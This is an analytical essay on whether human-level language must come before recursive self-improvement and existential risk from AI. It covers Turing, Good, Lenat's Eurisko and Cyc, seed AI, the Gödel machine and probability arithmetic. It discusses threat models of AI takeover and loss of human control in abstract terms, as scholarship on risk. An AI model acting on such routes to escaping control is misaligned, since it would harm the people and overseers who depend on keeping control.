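# Is human-level language a precondition for recursive self-improvement and existential risk from AI?

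## What the claim says and what would show it false

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle ordinary human language, in tasks ranging from deciding whether a film review is favourable to open conversation on any subject. Some writers claim that an artificial intelligence cannot improve itself without limit, or threaten humanity's survival, until it handles language about as well as people do. Others reply that a machine could improve itself first and learn language later, or do irreparable harm without ever learning it.

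Human-level language is the ability to understand and produce ordinary language about as well as a competent adult. Any single test measures only part of this ability. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, gave an example in a 2020 magazine article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints with objections. He told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. An adult sees at once that "it" means the trophy, since a bag that was too large would be no obstacle. A program that solves a thousand such puzzles can use facts about the world to match pronouns to things, but it might still fail to follow a long argument.

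Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself or its successor better at making further improvements. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI that designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on. A chess program that trains against itself doesn't qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve.

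There is no agreement on how much human help the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon found that they had to be clearer about what they meant by it. The term might or might not cover a process in which people still carry out some of the steps, or one in which they only supply hardware and approve proposals. On the looser understanding, Conitzer writes, recursive self-improvement seems to be happening already. He also asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions) from scratch. It did so from one prompt, but the result was far weaker than the system that built it. AI can therefore already build AI, but the process is not recursive self-improvement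 if each system is weaker than the one that built it.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that sustains itself, speeds up and carries AI far past human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as compressing years of advances into months or less. In their account, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Such a loop can run without exploding. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds that some version of it already operates inside AI companies, and reserves the word "explosion" for a loop that can keep accelerating without more chips or researchers.

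*Existential Risk* restates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential risk from AI into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster from which humanity recovers does not qualify, however severe it is.

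### Two claims that people run together

The improvement claim is that sustained recursive self-improvement requires human-level language. The risk claim is that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe without human-level language. Inferring one from the other requires an extra premise.

If the improvement claim is true and no machine has human-level language, then no machine is improving itself in a sustained way. To conclude that humanity is safe from AI, we must also assume that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only through sustained self-improvement.

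Sienicki and Sienicki list several possible routes to harm: harmful use by people (where the system may work exactly as intended), failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes unsafe systems into use. They add that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. They also stress that severe harm is far from extinction, because human populations are scattered and can adapt, so every step from accident to permanent loss needs its own evidence. Their list therefore does not refute the risk claim, but anyone who derives that claim from the improvement claim has to rule out each route separately. Chan and colleagues support the same point when they write that an explosion could bring forward the dangers of biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control, which implies that these dangers might have come without it.

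The risk claim does not entail the improvement claim either. Suppose a program with no knowledge of human language spent years making itself better at designing algorithms, but understood people so poorly that any technician could switch it off. That would show that self-improvement does not require human-level language, but existential risk might still require it.

### What "precondition" can mean

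A necessary condition is one without which an outcome cannot occur, while a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life, but a planet could have both and no people. Similarly, machines could converse perfectly for decades without improving themselves or harming anyone, and human-level language could still be necessary for recursive self-improvement and existential risk. The claim about self-improvement would be shown false only by an AI that recursively improved itself without human-level language, and the claim about risk only by an AI that posed an existential risk without it.

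J. S. Hall makes a related point about intelligence in general. If people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine can keep improving without bound. Starting a process of improvement is different from sustaining it, and "precondition" could mean a requirement for either, or something weaker than both.

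**Language is needed to start.** On this reading, no AI can take even the first recursive step until it has human-level language. A single program with language well below an adult's would refute this if it made itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements, even if the gain was small and the process soon stopped. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to start. He guessed that it was roughly the human level, though he could not exclude a sub-human starter. He also saw reasons to think that human-level intelligence might not be enough, because human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. If the threshold is that uncertain, this reading is a conjecture about where it lies. Language is also only one candidate for the threshold.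 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* instead proposes a formal capacity for self-reference.

**Language is needed to sustain self-improvement.** On this reading, self-improvement may begin without human-level language but must stall unless the system acquires it. The claim would be false if a system's improvements kept compounding while its language stayed below human level throughout. A system that started out knowing only code, later learned to read and then improved rapidly would refute the claim that language is needed to start self-improvement, but not this one.

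In Tadepalli's model, self-improvement stalls unless both capability and efficiency grow fast enough. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that machines can do, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. For an explosion to occur, each must double more than once every time cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the computing power used by training and experiments, which might also be a bottleneck. Language is not one of the two conditions, so it could matter only indirectly, most obviously if a machine without it could not do some research tasks.

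Suppose, as an invented figure, that a fifth of all AI research tasks need human-level language and that machines never acquire it, so people must keep doing those tasks. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 for how well one task's output can substitute for another's. With that value, total research output in his formula can't exceed about 62 times what the human researchers would produce alone, however many automated researchers work on the other tasks. If half the tasks need language, the limit is about six times. Because ideas get harder to find, progress eventually slows when research output is capped, so the sustain reading is true. But with up to sixty times today's research output, AI could still advance a long way before the slowdown, so the sustain reading is less reassuring than it sounds.

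**Language tends to arrive first.** This is the weakest reading, and it concerns only the usual order of events. Developers may solve language before they automate research because text is plentiful and conversational products sell. One program that improved itself without language would be an exception to the tendency, and only a run of such cases would show the reading false. This makes it hard to refute, since there is only one history of AI. It also offers little protection, because a tendency for language to come first wouldn't prevent a system from improving itself without it.

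If machines master language and then begin to improve themselves, that history will fit all of these readings equally well. The order of events cannot show that language is necessary for self-improvement rather than something that tends to come first. Evidence about whether a system uses its language when it improves itself, and about how far systems without language can get, could distinguish between the readings.

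### The claim as a probability

Let R be an AI-caused existential catastrophe and L the arrival of human-level language in machines, both within the same period, say this century. P(R|L) is the probability of R given L. Any estimate of R divides into the futures with L and the futures without it:

P(R) = P(R|L) × P(L) + P(R|not L) × P(not L)

Read strictly, the risk claim sets P(R|not L) to zero. The second term vanishes, and dividing by P(L) leaves:

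P(R|L) = P(R) / P(L)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives catastrophe a 4% chance and human-level language a 40% chance. If catastrophe requires human-level language, then P(R|L) is 4/40, or 10%. Learning that human-level language has arrived would therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 10%, and learning that it never will would lower the estimate to zero. The precondition also means that P(R) can't exceed P(L), so someone who gives human-level language a 2% chance can't also give catastrophe a 4% chance.

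Now suppose that P(R|not L) is 1% instead of zero, and keep the overall risk at 4%. Futures without L make up 60% of the total and contribute 0.6 percentage points of risk. The other 3.4 points come from futures with L, so P(R|L) falls from 10% to 8.5%. This is a small correction for someone who has already seen L arrive, but a large one for someone who relies on its absence, because they thought they faced no risk and in fact face a 1% risk. Futures they considered safe now account for 15% of the total risk (0.6 points out of 4), and if they dropped every precaution in those futures, nothing protects them from it. The absence of L still lowers the risk from 4% to 1%, but not to zero.

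Doubt about L itself weakens the reassurance in a similar way. Suppose the condition is strict, but our person is only 90% sure that machines will lack human-level language throughout the period. The other 10%, multiplied by the 10% risk that comes with L, again gives 1%. An unreliable language test can therefore undermine the reassurance as much as a condition that has exceptions. So can a mistake about time, because the lack of human-level language in machines today is weak evidence about the rest of the century.

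Once L is certain, P(L) is 1 and the formula becomes P(R|L) = P(R). The ceiling on P(R) is then 100%, which rules nothing out. The risk claim may still be true, just as it is true that fires need oxygen, but it can no longer lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Anyone who wants reassurance has to find another requirement that is still missing. The same arithmetic applies to the improvement claim if R stands for sustained recursive self-improvement.

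### How people have used the claim

People have used the claim both as reassurance and as a warning sign, sometimes in the same article. After Alexa failed with the trophy, Etzioni wrote that "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". He then named substantive dialogue on a rich topic as one of four "canaries", or early warning signs. The others were programs that frame their own learning problems, self-driving cars and AI doctors. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarised the argument for a forum concerned with such risks: there will be warning signs, and then ample time to prepare.

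The *Response* objects to that second step. If the canaries signal that human-level AI is close, they cannot also be evidence that plenty of time remains, and the preparations might take many years. The objection seems right. The absence of L provides safety only while it lasts, and anyone who plans to start work when L arrives is assuming a long gap between L and R. The claim that language is necessary implies nothing about the length of that gap.

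Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to turn the canary metaphor into a method. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. A canary is a milestone that makes many others possible, or a bottleneck that all later milestones depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone name natural language understanding as a faculty that could qualify. In an illustration about manipulating voters, they suppose that weak language ability holds back automated social media accounts, because people leave the chat once they notice they are talking to a program. Regulators would then watch for progress in language.

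Their trial map for machines at the level of an average adult is different. Starting from interviews with 25 experts, they drew the links themselves and picked out three likely canaries: a certain kind of abstract internal representation, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that nobody can see. On this map, the first of these makes grammar possible. They call the map far from definitive, but if it is right, at least one part of language results from a deeper ability, and anyone waiting for fluent grammar would miss the earlier warning sign.

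The claim can also steer research, since a developer who believes that self-improvement depends on language will work on language. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) proposes recursive self-improvement entirely in language, with an agent whose outputs become its later inputs. It argues that language can express a vast range of human thinking, and that people have built new languages, including those of mathematics and programming, within existing ones. On this view, natural language may be a sufficient basis for recursive self-improvement. That is a reason to try using language, but it leaves open whether a machine could improve itself recursively by other means.

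## 1950 to 1995: language as the way to human knowledge

According to the knowledge argument, an AI must be able to read what humans know before it can build a better AI. Nobody put it in quite those words between 1950 and 1995, but its parts appear in a proposal for educating a machine, a theory of why a machine would have to store meanings, and one researcher's explanation of why his discovery programs stopped making discoveries.

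### Turing's test and his child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity, and his examples included writing a sonnet, adding two numbers and choosing a chess move. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

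Turing offered success in the game as good evidence of thinking, but he did not claim that everything that thinks would succeed. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "very strong", but replied that we needn't worry about it if a machine plays the game well. His reply doesn't address machines that fail. A machine that could design excellent machines but could not hold a conversation would lose at once, and we could not infer from this whether it could improve itself.

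At the end of the paper, Turing gave language another role, in the education of a machine. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with so little mechanism and so many blank sheets that it would be easy to program, and he guessed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but each carries very little information, so Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education can succeed without the usual senses if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

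This argument is about the speed of teaching, and a symbolic language for giving orders is much more limited than ordinary English. Turing also left open whether English had to come first. He suggested two places to begin: an abstract activity such as chess, or good sense organs followed by lessons in understanding and speaking English. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both.

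### What Good wrote about meaning

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good devotes far more of the paper to memory and meaning than to this often-quoted argument, because he thought the machine would need a physical representation of both.

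His reason is that discarding the exact sounds and words of speech leaves less to store and process. People often remember for years what an explanation meant, but seldom how it was worded. Good compares this with communication equipment that receives a distorted pulse, restores its clean shape and discards the noise, which he calls regeneration. A listener does much the same when she reduces sounds to words, then words to meaning.

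To estimate the saving roughly, Good supposes that people can express every proposition in a hundred ways and that a brain stores each wording separately. To associate two propositions, the brain must link every wording of one to every wording of the other, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 links. If it stores each meaning once, it needs only one link. Good admits that the hundred is a pure guess, but the saving is the square of whatever the true number is. The saving matters most for long-term memory, because recalling one fact usually depends on having several related facts in mind.

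Good then had to say what a stored meaning might physically be. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that an idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups, subassemblies, which can stay active after the main assembly has gone quiet and so affect which assembly comes next. A statement's meaning to a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. As a first approximation he wrote this as a formula. Let s be the statement, T the listener's train of thought so far, G her frame of mind and A a possible next thought:

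meaning of s = log [ P(A | T, G, s) / P(A | T, G, not s) ], for every A, T and G

Suppose a driver is six times as likely to think next of a detour after hearing "the bridge is shut" as after hearing that it isn't. That thought then contributes log 6 to the statement's meaning. Good compares telling someone a statement is true with telling them it is false, rather than with telling them nothing, because he did not want its meaning to depend on whether the listener already believed it.

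No programmer could write out such a table for every train of thought, but Good did not think anyone would have to. He expected an artificial neural network to "largely take care of" semantics if its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its senses and its means of acting. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. A theory of meaning might help its teacher, but no more than it would help a child's teacher. Good also considered an alternative, a "canonical language" in which every statement could be reduced to one standard form, but this would require solving all the problems of semantics. He suspected that designing such a language might be logically impossible or might itself take an ultraintelligent machine, in which case superhuman intelligence would have to come first.

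Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine must either be fluent in ordinary language or be able to become so, but most of his reasons concern usefulness. An instructor could teach the machine quickly, the machine could later teach the instructor quickly, and people would want it to translate and perhaps to write fine prose. Only one reason would make language strictly necessary. Good thinks it "very possible" that natural languages are an essential ingredient of scientific imagination, though he allows that something analogous to natural language might do instead. His requirement also allows for a machine that starts without language and learns it later.

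Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. These include language, so such a machine surpasses people at language by definition. His step from ultraintelligence to an intelligence explosion, however, uses only the ability to design machines. Good does not discuss a machine that is superhuman at design and poor at conversation, and he gives no argument that every self-improving machine must have language.

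He also concluded that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape, because a baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds impressed him more than anything later in its intellectual development.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. It would need language to tell us, so language here is part of the hoped-for protection rather than the threat.

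### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that searched for new mathematical concepts. AM, which appeared in 1976, started with about a hundred simple concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes how some heuristics steered AM towards promising topics, experiments and definitions, while others scored the results for usefulness and interest. AM stored the new concepts and used them in further searches.

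Each concept was a short piece of LISP code, and AM made new concepts by altering the code. For example, a piece of code might check whether two lists are equal by going down both and comparing the items in pairs. If AM deleted the comparison, the code would check only whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes often produced sensible mathematics because LISP and mathematics are deeply related, as Lenat came to realise (*EURISKO*, 1983).

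Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM could open up a new field but could not find powerful new heuristics for working in it. Lenat tried to fix this by treating heuristics as another field to explore. At first, when his program altered heuristics written as blocks of LISP code, the results were nearly always useless or worse. He then designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions and other properties. With this language, a small change to one slot usually produced a heuristic that at least made sense.

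Eurisko, the program built on this language, ran three loops, one inside another:

1. It chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time.
2. Within the topic it chose a task, such as finding examples of a concept. It rechecked the reasons for the top-rated task, lowered the rating if they had gone stale, and moved on to the next task if that one now scored higher.
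3. Within the task it chose relevant heuristics and ran them one at a time.

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so some heuristics could operate on other heuristics. Lenat reports results in eight domains, including three-dimensional computer chips, fleets for a space-war game called Traveller, and the discovery of heuristics that help discover heuristics. Eurisko's fleets won Traveller tournaments, though Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the wins.

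A program that finds better ways of finding heuristics is improving its ability to improve. If Lenat's report is right, Eurisko took at least a small recursive step of this kind without anything close to an adult's command of language. That counts against the view that self-improvement cannot start without human-level language. I would not give this too much weight, because the evidence is Lenat's own account of a program he was steering.

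The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich complained that AM's behaviour was a success but the research method was not, because nobody had run the follow-up studies to explain why AM worked and why it stopped.

Lenat also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled its own loops. He stored that code as a set of concepts so that the program could modify it. Its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat attributed to Eurisko's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

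Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) gave a broader diagnosis in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They wrote that several thousand hours of computing time had shown Eurisko to be limited by how little knowledge it started with, not by processor speed or its ways of representing ideas. They compared it to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the trees to spread. New learning builds on what a learner already knows, so a program that knows little learns slowly.

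The diagnosis is plausible, but it was Lenat's third in about a decade. He had earlier blamed missing heuristics and an unsuitable language for writing them. The direct test would have been to give Eurisko far more knowledge and run it again. The kind of knowledge also matters, since knowing more about programming might have helped Eurisko debug its control loop, but knowing that water flows downhill would not have. Even if a lack of knowledge stopped Eurisko, it doesn't follow that the knowledge had to come through ordinary language.

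### Knowledge first, then reading

Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author, was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Lenat and Feigenbaum's "knowledge principle" holds that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, and that general methods of reasoning matter much less.

Their best example is Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For one formula, C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814, rules for reading a mass spectrum to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance then left only one, so the program hardly needed a good search method.

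Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities, however. A program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed the "breadth hypothesis", which says that to cope with the unexpected, an intelligent system must often fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. They admitted that they had less hard evidence for this than for the knowledge principle. They estimated that an adult's shared background knowledge was about a million concepts. In one calculation, they multiplied Marvin Minsky's guess of four new long-term memories an hour by the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21 to get 800,000.

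Their plan had three stages. People would first enter a large body of general knowledge by hand, which would cost about $50 million and take about 200 person-years of work over a decade. The system would then learn mainly by reading. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would have to learn by discovery, through its own research.

The system reaches the crossover point when it learns as fast by reading as it does from people entering knowledge by hand. If K is the amount the system knows, this happens when r(K) = h, where r(K) is the rate of learning by reading and h is the rate of hand entry. The hand rate h stays roughly constant, while r(K) rises with K because a reader with more background knowledge understands more of each page. As an invented example, suppose staff enter 500 facts a day and the system learns one fact a day from reading for every 2,000 it already knows. The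 crossover then comes at a million facts. From there, reading alone would double the system's knowledge in about 3.8 years, compared with 5.5 years by hand entry alone, and the advantage would keep growing.

Both rates fall to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, where nobody can supply the next fact. Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph shows discovery speeding up as knowledge grows, but they wrote that only a program beyond the frontier would show whether the curve bends upwards or downwards.

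In this plan, language therefore takes the system from a hand-built start to the edge of what people know, and open-ended improvement comes afterwards. In principle, people could type in everything up to that edge, and the two authors thought that machine learning might overtake reading for a while. They treat knowledge as the requirement and language as the fastest way to supply it. Language is a precondition for recursive self-improvement on this account only if every other way of supplying the knowledge is too slow or leaves out something essential.

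### The crossover that did not come

Lenat had already begun the first stage in 1984, when he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) introduced the project and explained how the knowledge base would become easier to extend as it grew. Someone adding a fact would find a similar entry, copy it and edit the differences, and the more entries there were, the closer the match would be. The team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and mostly entered what each writer had assumed readers already knew.

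Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, predicted that around the end of 1994 it would become cost-effective to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. Cyc had about half a million entries when he wrote, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994". He also described another way to get the necessary knowledge, similar to Turing's child machine: giving a system the right instincts and a body, letting it bump into walls, teaching it to talk and sending it to kindergarten.

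The date passed, and Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had about a million handmade axioms and was "now moving toward the transition point". His hopes had shifted to the next ten years. Counting entries exaggerates the shortfall, because one general rule can replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc has a thousand occupations, and a single rule that unrelated occupations rarely overlap replaces about a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". The more serious failure was that Cyc still did not learn mainly by reading. It later grew to some 30 million assertions without reaching that point.

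In the book chapter *Doug Lenat*, Lenat gives his project a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works. The chapter also mentions critics who thought he was following classical AI into a dead end.

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to the details of building a system, skipping the theory of meaning and representation that should connect the two. He argued that what a symbol means depends on its use and circumstances, and that intelligence requires taking part in the world. In his view, a vast store of explicit statements would lack that connection to the world.

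Cyc's history gives some support to the point about circumstances. The team first tried to store Cyc's assertions in one common pool, without context. Later they had to label each assertion with the contexts in which it holds, since even "you can't see people's hearts" is false during heart surgery. These labels do not meet Smith's demand for participation in the world. If he was right about that, reading alone could not give a machine human knowledge, however well it handled sentences, though language might still be necessary.

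Cyc's failure shows how hard it was to enter human knowledge by hand, not that a self-improving machine can do without it. Lenat called the relation between language and knowledge a chicken-and-egg problem, because a program needs knowledge to understand text, and most of that knowledge is in text. He saw hand entry as the only way out and thought that word statistics could not settle the hard cases. Language models later put that judgement in serious doubt by learning language and facts together from text.

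### Why people called language "AI-complete"

One of Lenat's hard cases was a pair of sentences about police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". The grammar is the same, but "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a similar example, "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York". To know who was flying, a reader needs to know about statues, air travel and what passengers can see from a window. Programmers can supply the facts needed for any one text, but other texts require different facts. A program able to interpret any text would need something close to all of common knowledge.

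Researchers concluded from such examples that understanding language was as hard as building general human-level AI, and they called problems this hard AI-complete. Computer scientists usually credit the term to Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

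Mathematicians have proved those translations, but nobody has proved the equivalents for AI-completeness, which rests on two informal arguments. The first is that a machine able to discuss any subject as well as an adult must have an adult's knowledge and reasoning, much as Turing supposed when he chose conversation for his game. The second is that a machine with general human-level intelligence could learn a language, since people do.

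If both arguments hold, language and general intelligence should arrive at about the same time, but that doesn't make language a precondition, because either could come first. Similarly, a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would solve the others, so programmers could start with whichever they liked. Engineers might build a general reasoner and then teach it to talk, or build a fluent talker and find that it could reason. Even a short delay between the two could matter, because a general reasoner might need months to learn a language and could work on its own design in the meantime.

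The label also applies only to general intelligence, and self-improvement may require less. Eurisko modified its own heuristics with a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge. It soon stalled, but advocates of seed AI later argued that a better-designed program of limited scope need not stall.

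## 2001 to 2014: the case for self-improvement before language

Between 2001 and 2014, several writers argued that a machine could keep improving itself even if it could not hold an ordinary conversation. None had built such a machine. They based their argument on proposed designs, a mathematical definition and the example of natural selection, which produced human intelligence without using language.

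### Seed AI

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Despite the name, he did not think anyone could rely on a tiny program growing into a mind from almost nothing. A seed AI would need some general intelligence before its design brought any benefit, and most of the paper is about how to build that intelligence. Even then, it would start with small parts of its own code, where programmers could give it a clear measure of success, and the programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages.

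In his theory, a mind has five levels. Code (or neurons) supports the senses, and the mind forms concepts from sensory experience. Concepts combine into thoughts, and sequences of thoughts make up deliberation, which includes planning and design. Someone who hears "triangular light bulb" combines two concepts into a picture, perhaps a glass pyramid with rounded edges. Words are labels that call up concepts, and grammar shows which concept modifies which.

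Human thought therefore seems closely tied to language, but Yudkowsky thought an AI would not have to talk to itself in sentences. In his account, thought and language evolved together, and human thought probably took over some machinery that had evolved for speech. A designer starting afresh could provide the same functions in another form. The AI would need a record of its own thoughts that it could inspect and a way to mark which concept applies to which, but neither would have to be in English. He concluded that language need not be "a necessary prerequisite of deliberation", and that real conversation might come much later, as one skill among many.

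This conclusion holds only if the designer replaces everything that language contributes to human thought, and Yudkowsky names only some of those contributions. If the full list is long, the AI might need an internal code as rich as a human language, which could be just as hard to build.

In his more distinctive argument, Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who draws a picture one pixel at a time. People see a chair at a glance because the brain has circuits for vision, but it has none for code, so they must reason through a program step by step. He proposes giving an AI a "codic modality", a sense for the structure of code. With this, and a computer's speed and immunity to boredom, an AI might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs. Self-improvement would then depend on a skill that suits machines better than humans, rather than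 on conversation, where humans have the advantage.

Yudkowsky also argued that a machine need not first absorb a huge stock of human knowledge. Engineers who didn't know how addition works might try to store every sum instead. For two 32-bit numbers they would need 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion, whereas a small circuit that adds bit by bit needs none of them. He thought much of common sense was similar. A mind that can picture a journey doesn't have to store the rule that someone who goes from A to B and then from B to C has gone from A to C.

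That reduces how much an AI would have to read, but only for facts it can work out by picturing a situation. Finding out which of two training methods works better takes an experiment, and an AI that couldn't read the result would have to run the experiment again. The knowledge argument therefore still applies to experimental results, and its strength depends on how many of them a machine needs and how quickly it can reproduce them.

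If a seed AI of this kind would work, self-improvement could start without human-level language. Yudkowsky claimed much less about whether it could be sustained. In his account, each round of improvement must reveal enough new improvements to make the next round possible, and he wrote that nobody knew at what point a machine could begin to do this unaided. It might learn to talk before that point. He also expected developers to attempt conversation as early as they could because the goal is so attractive, which fits the weak reading that language tends to arrive first.

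### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, is an exact definition of a self-improving program. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that works as follows:

1. It starts with some method of solving problems, which may be a poor one.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes.
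3. A proof searcher, which is part of the same code, looks for a proof that some rewrite of the code would be useful according to that formula.
4. As soon as it finds one, the program makes the rewrite.

Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) adds that the axioms include whatever the designers know about the environment, and that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher. Since the program can replace the part that finds improvements with a better one, it can improve its ability to improve. A proof must also show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, meaning that the program can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one.

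This definition does not include ordinary language. The axioms are formulas, and the program does not need to converse. If "cannot" in the improvement claim means logical impossibility, the Gödel machine refutes the reading in which self-improvement needs language to start, because its definition describes, without contradiction, a machine that improves itself without language.

Schmidhuber's paper on the Gödel machine doesn't show that anyone could build a useful one. Schmidhuber suggests that the proof searcher might use a form of Levin's universal search, which gives every candidate program a share of the computing time and halves that share for each extra bit of the program's length. Suppose a program of 60 bits, less than eight letters of text, would print the required proof in one second. It gets 1/2⁶⁰ of the time, so the search could take about 2⁶⁰ seconds, or 37 billion years, on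 one processor. Schmidhuber's claims of optimal efficiency are about how running time grows as problems get larger, and they allow for constant delays like this one. The machine could shorten the delay by rewriting its own searcher, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps.

Proof is also a very strict standard. Engineers adopt most changes because they test well, without proof that they are the best ones. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, "humans will not find one either". That may be true of provable rewrites, but people can still find changes that work even though nobody can prove them useful. Someone also has to write the axioms, which for a machine meant to do AI research would have to cover much of what researchers know. That would mean entering knowledge by hand again,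 the task that defeated Cyc.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite, let alone a long series of them, so it doesn't count against the view that language is needed to sustain self-improvement. It also doesn't count against the view that language tends to come first, because nobody has built the machine.

### How capable a process has to be

Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, including language. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this condition sufficient but far more than necessary. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, and it has no foresight or model of the world, yet it produced people by brute force. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. He thought an AI might fall between natural selection and a computer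 scientist. Such an AI would have less insight than the scientist but could try far more designs, and it would be much less wasteful than natural selection. Unlike either, it could immediately use each improvement in its search for the next.

He thought that if an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and working on many lines of research at once, could not start an intelligence explosion, nothing could. He treated this as an upper limit on the ability needed, and his median guess was well below it. He also noted that an AI could be very good at computer science while still poor at charming or manipulating people.

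Natural selection is weaker support for this than it looks. It shows that a process without language can produce an intelligent being, which removes one reason to think language is indispensable. But it is not an example of recursive self-improvement. Mutation and selection worked the same way before and after *Homo erectus* appeared, and none of that species' intelligence went into designing its descendants. Yudkowsky himself had made this point in 2002, when he called evolution and human culture "weakly" self-improving because a roughly constant process builds up a growing store of genes or knowledge.

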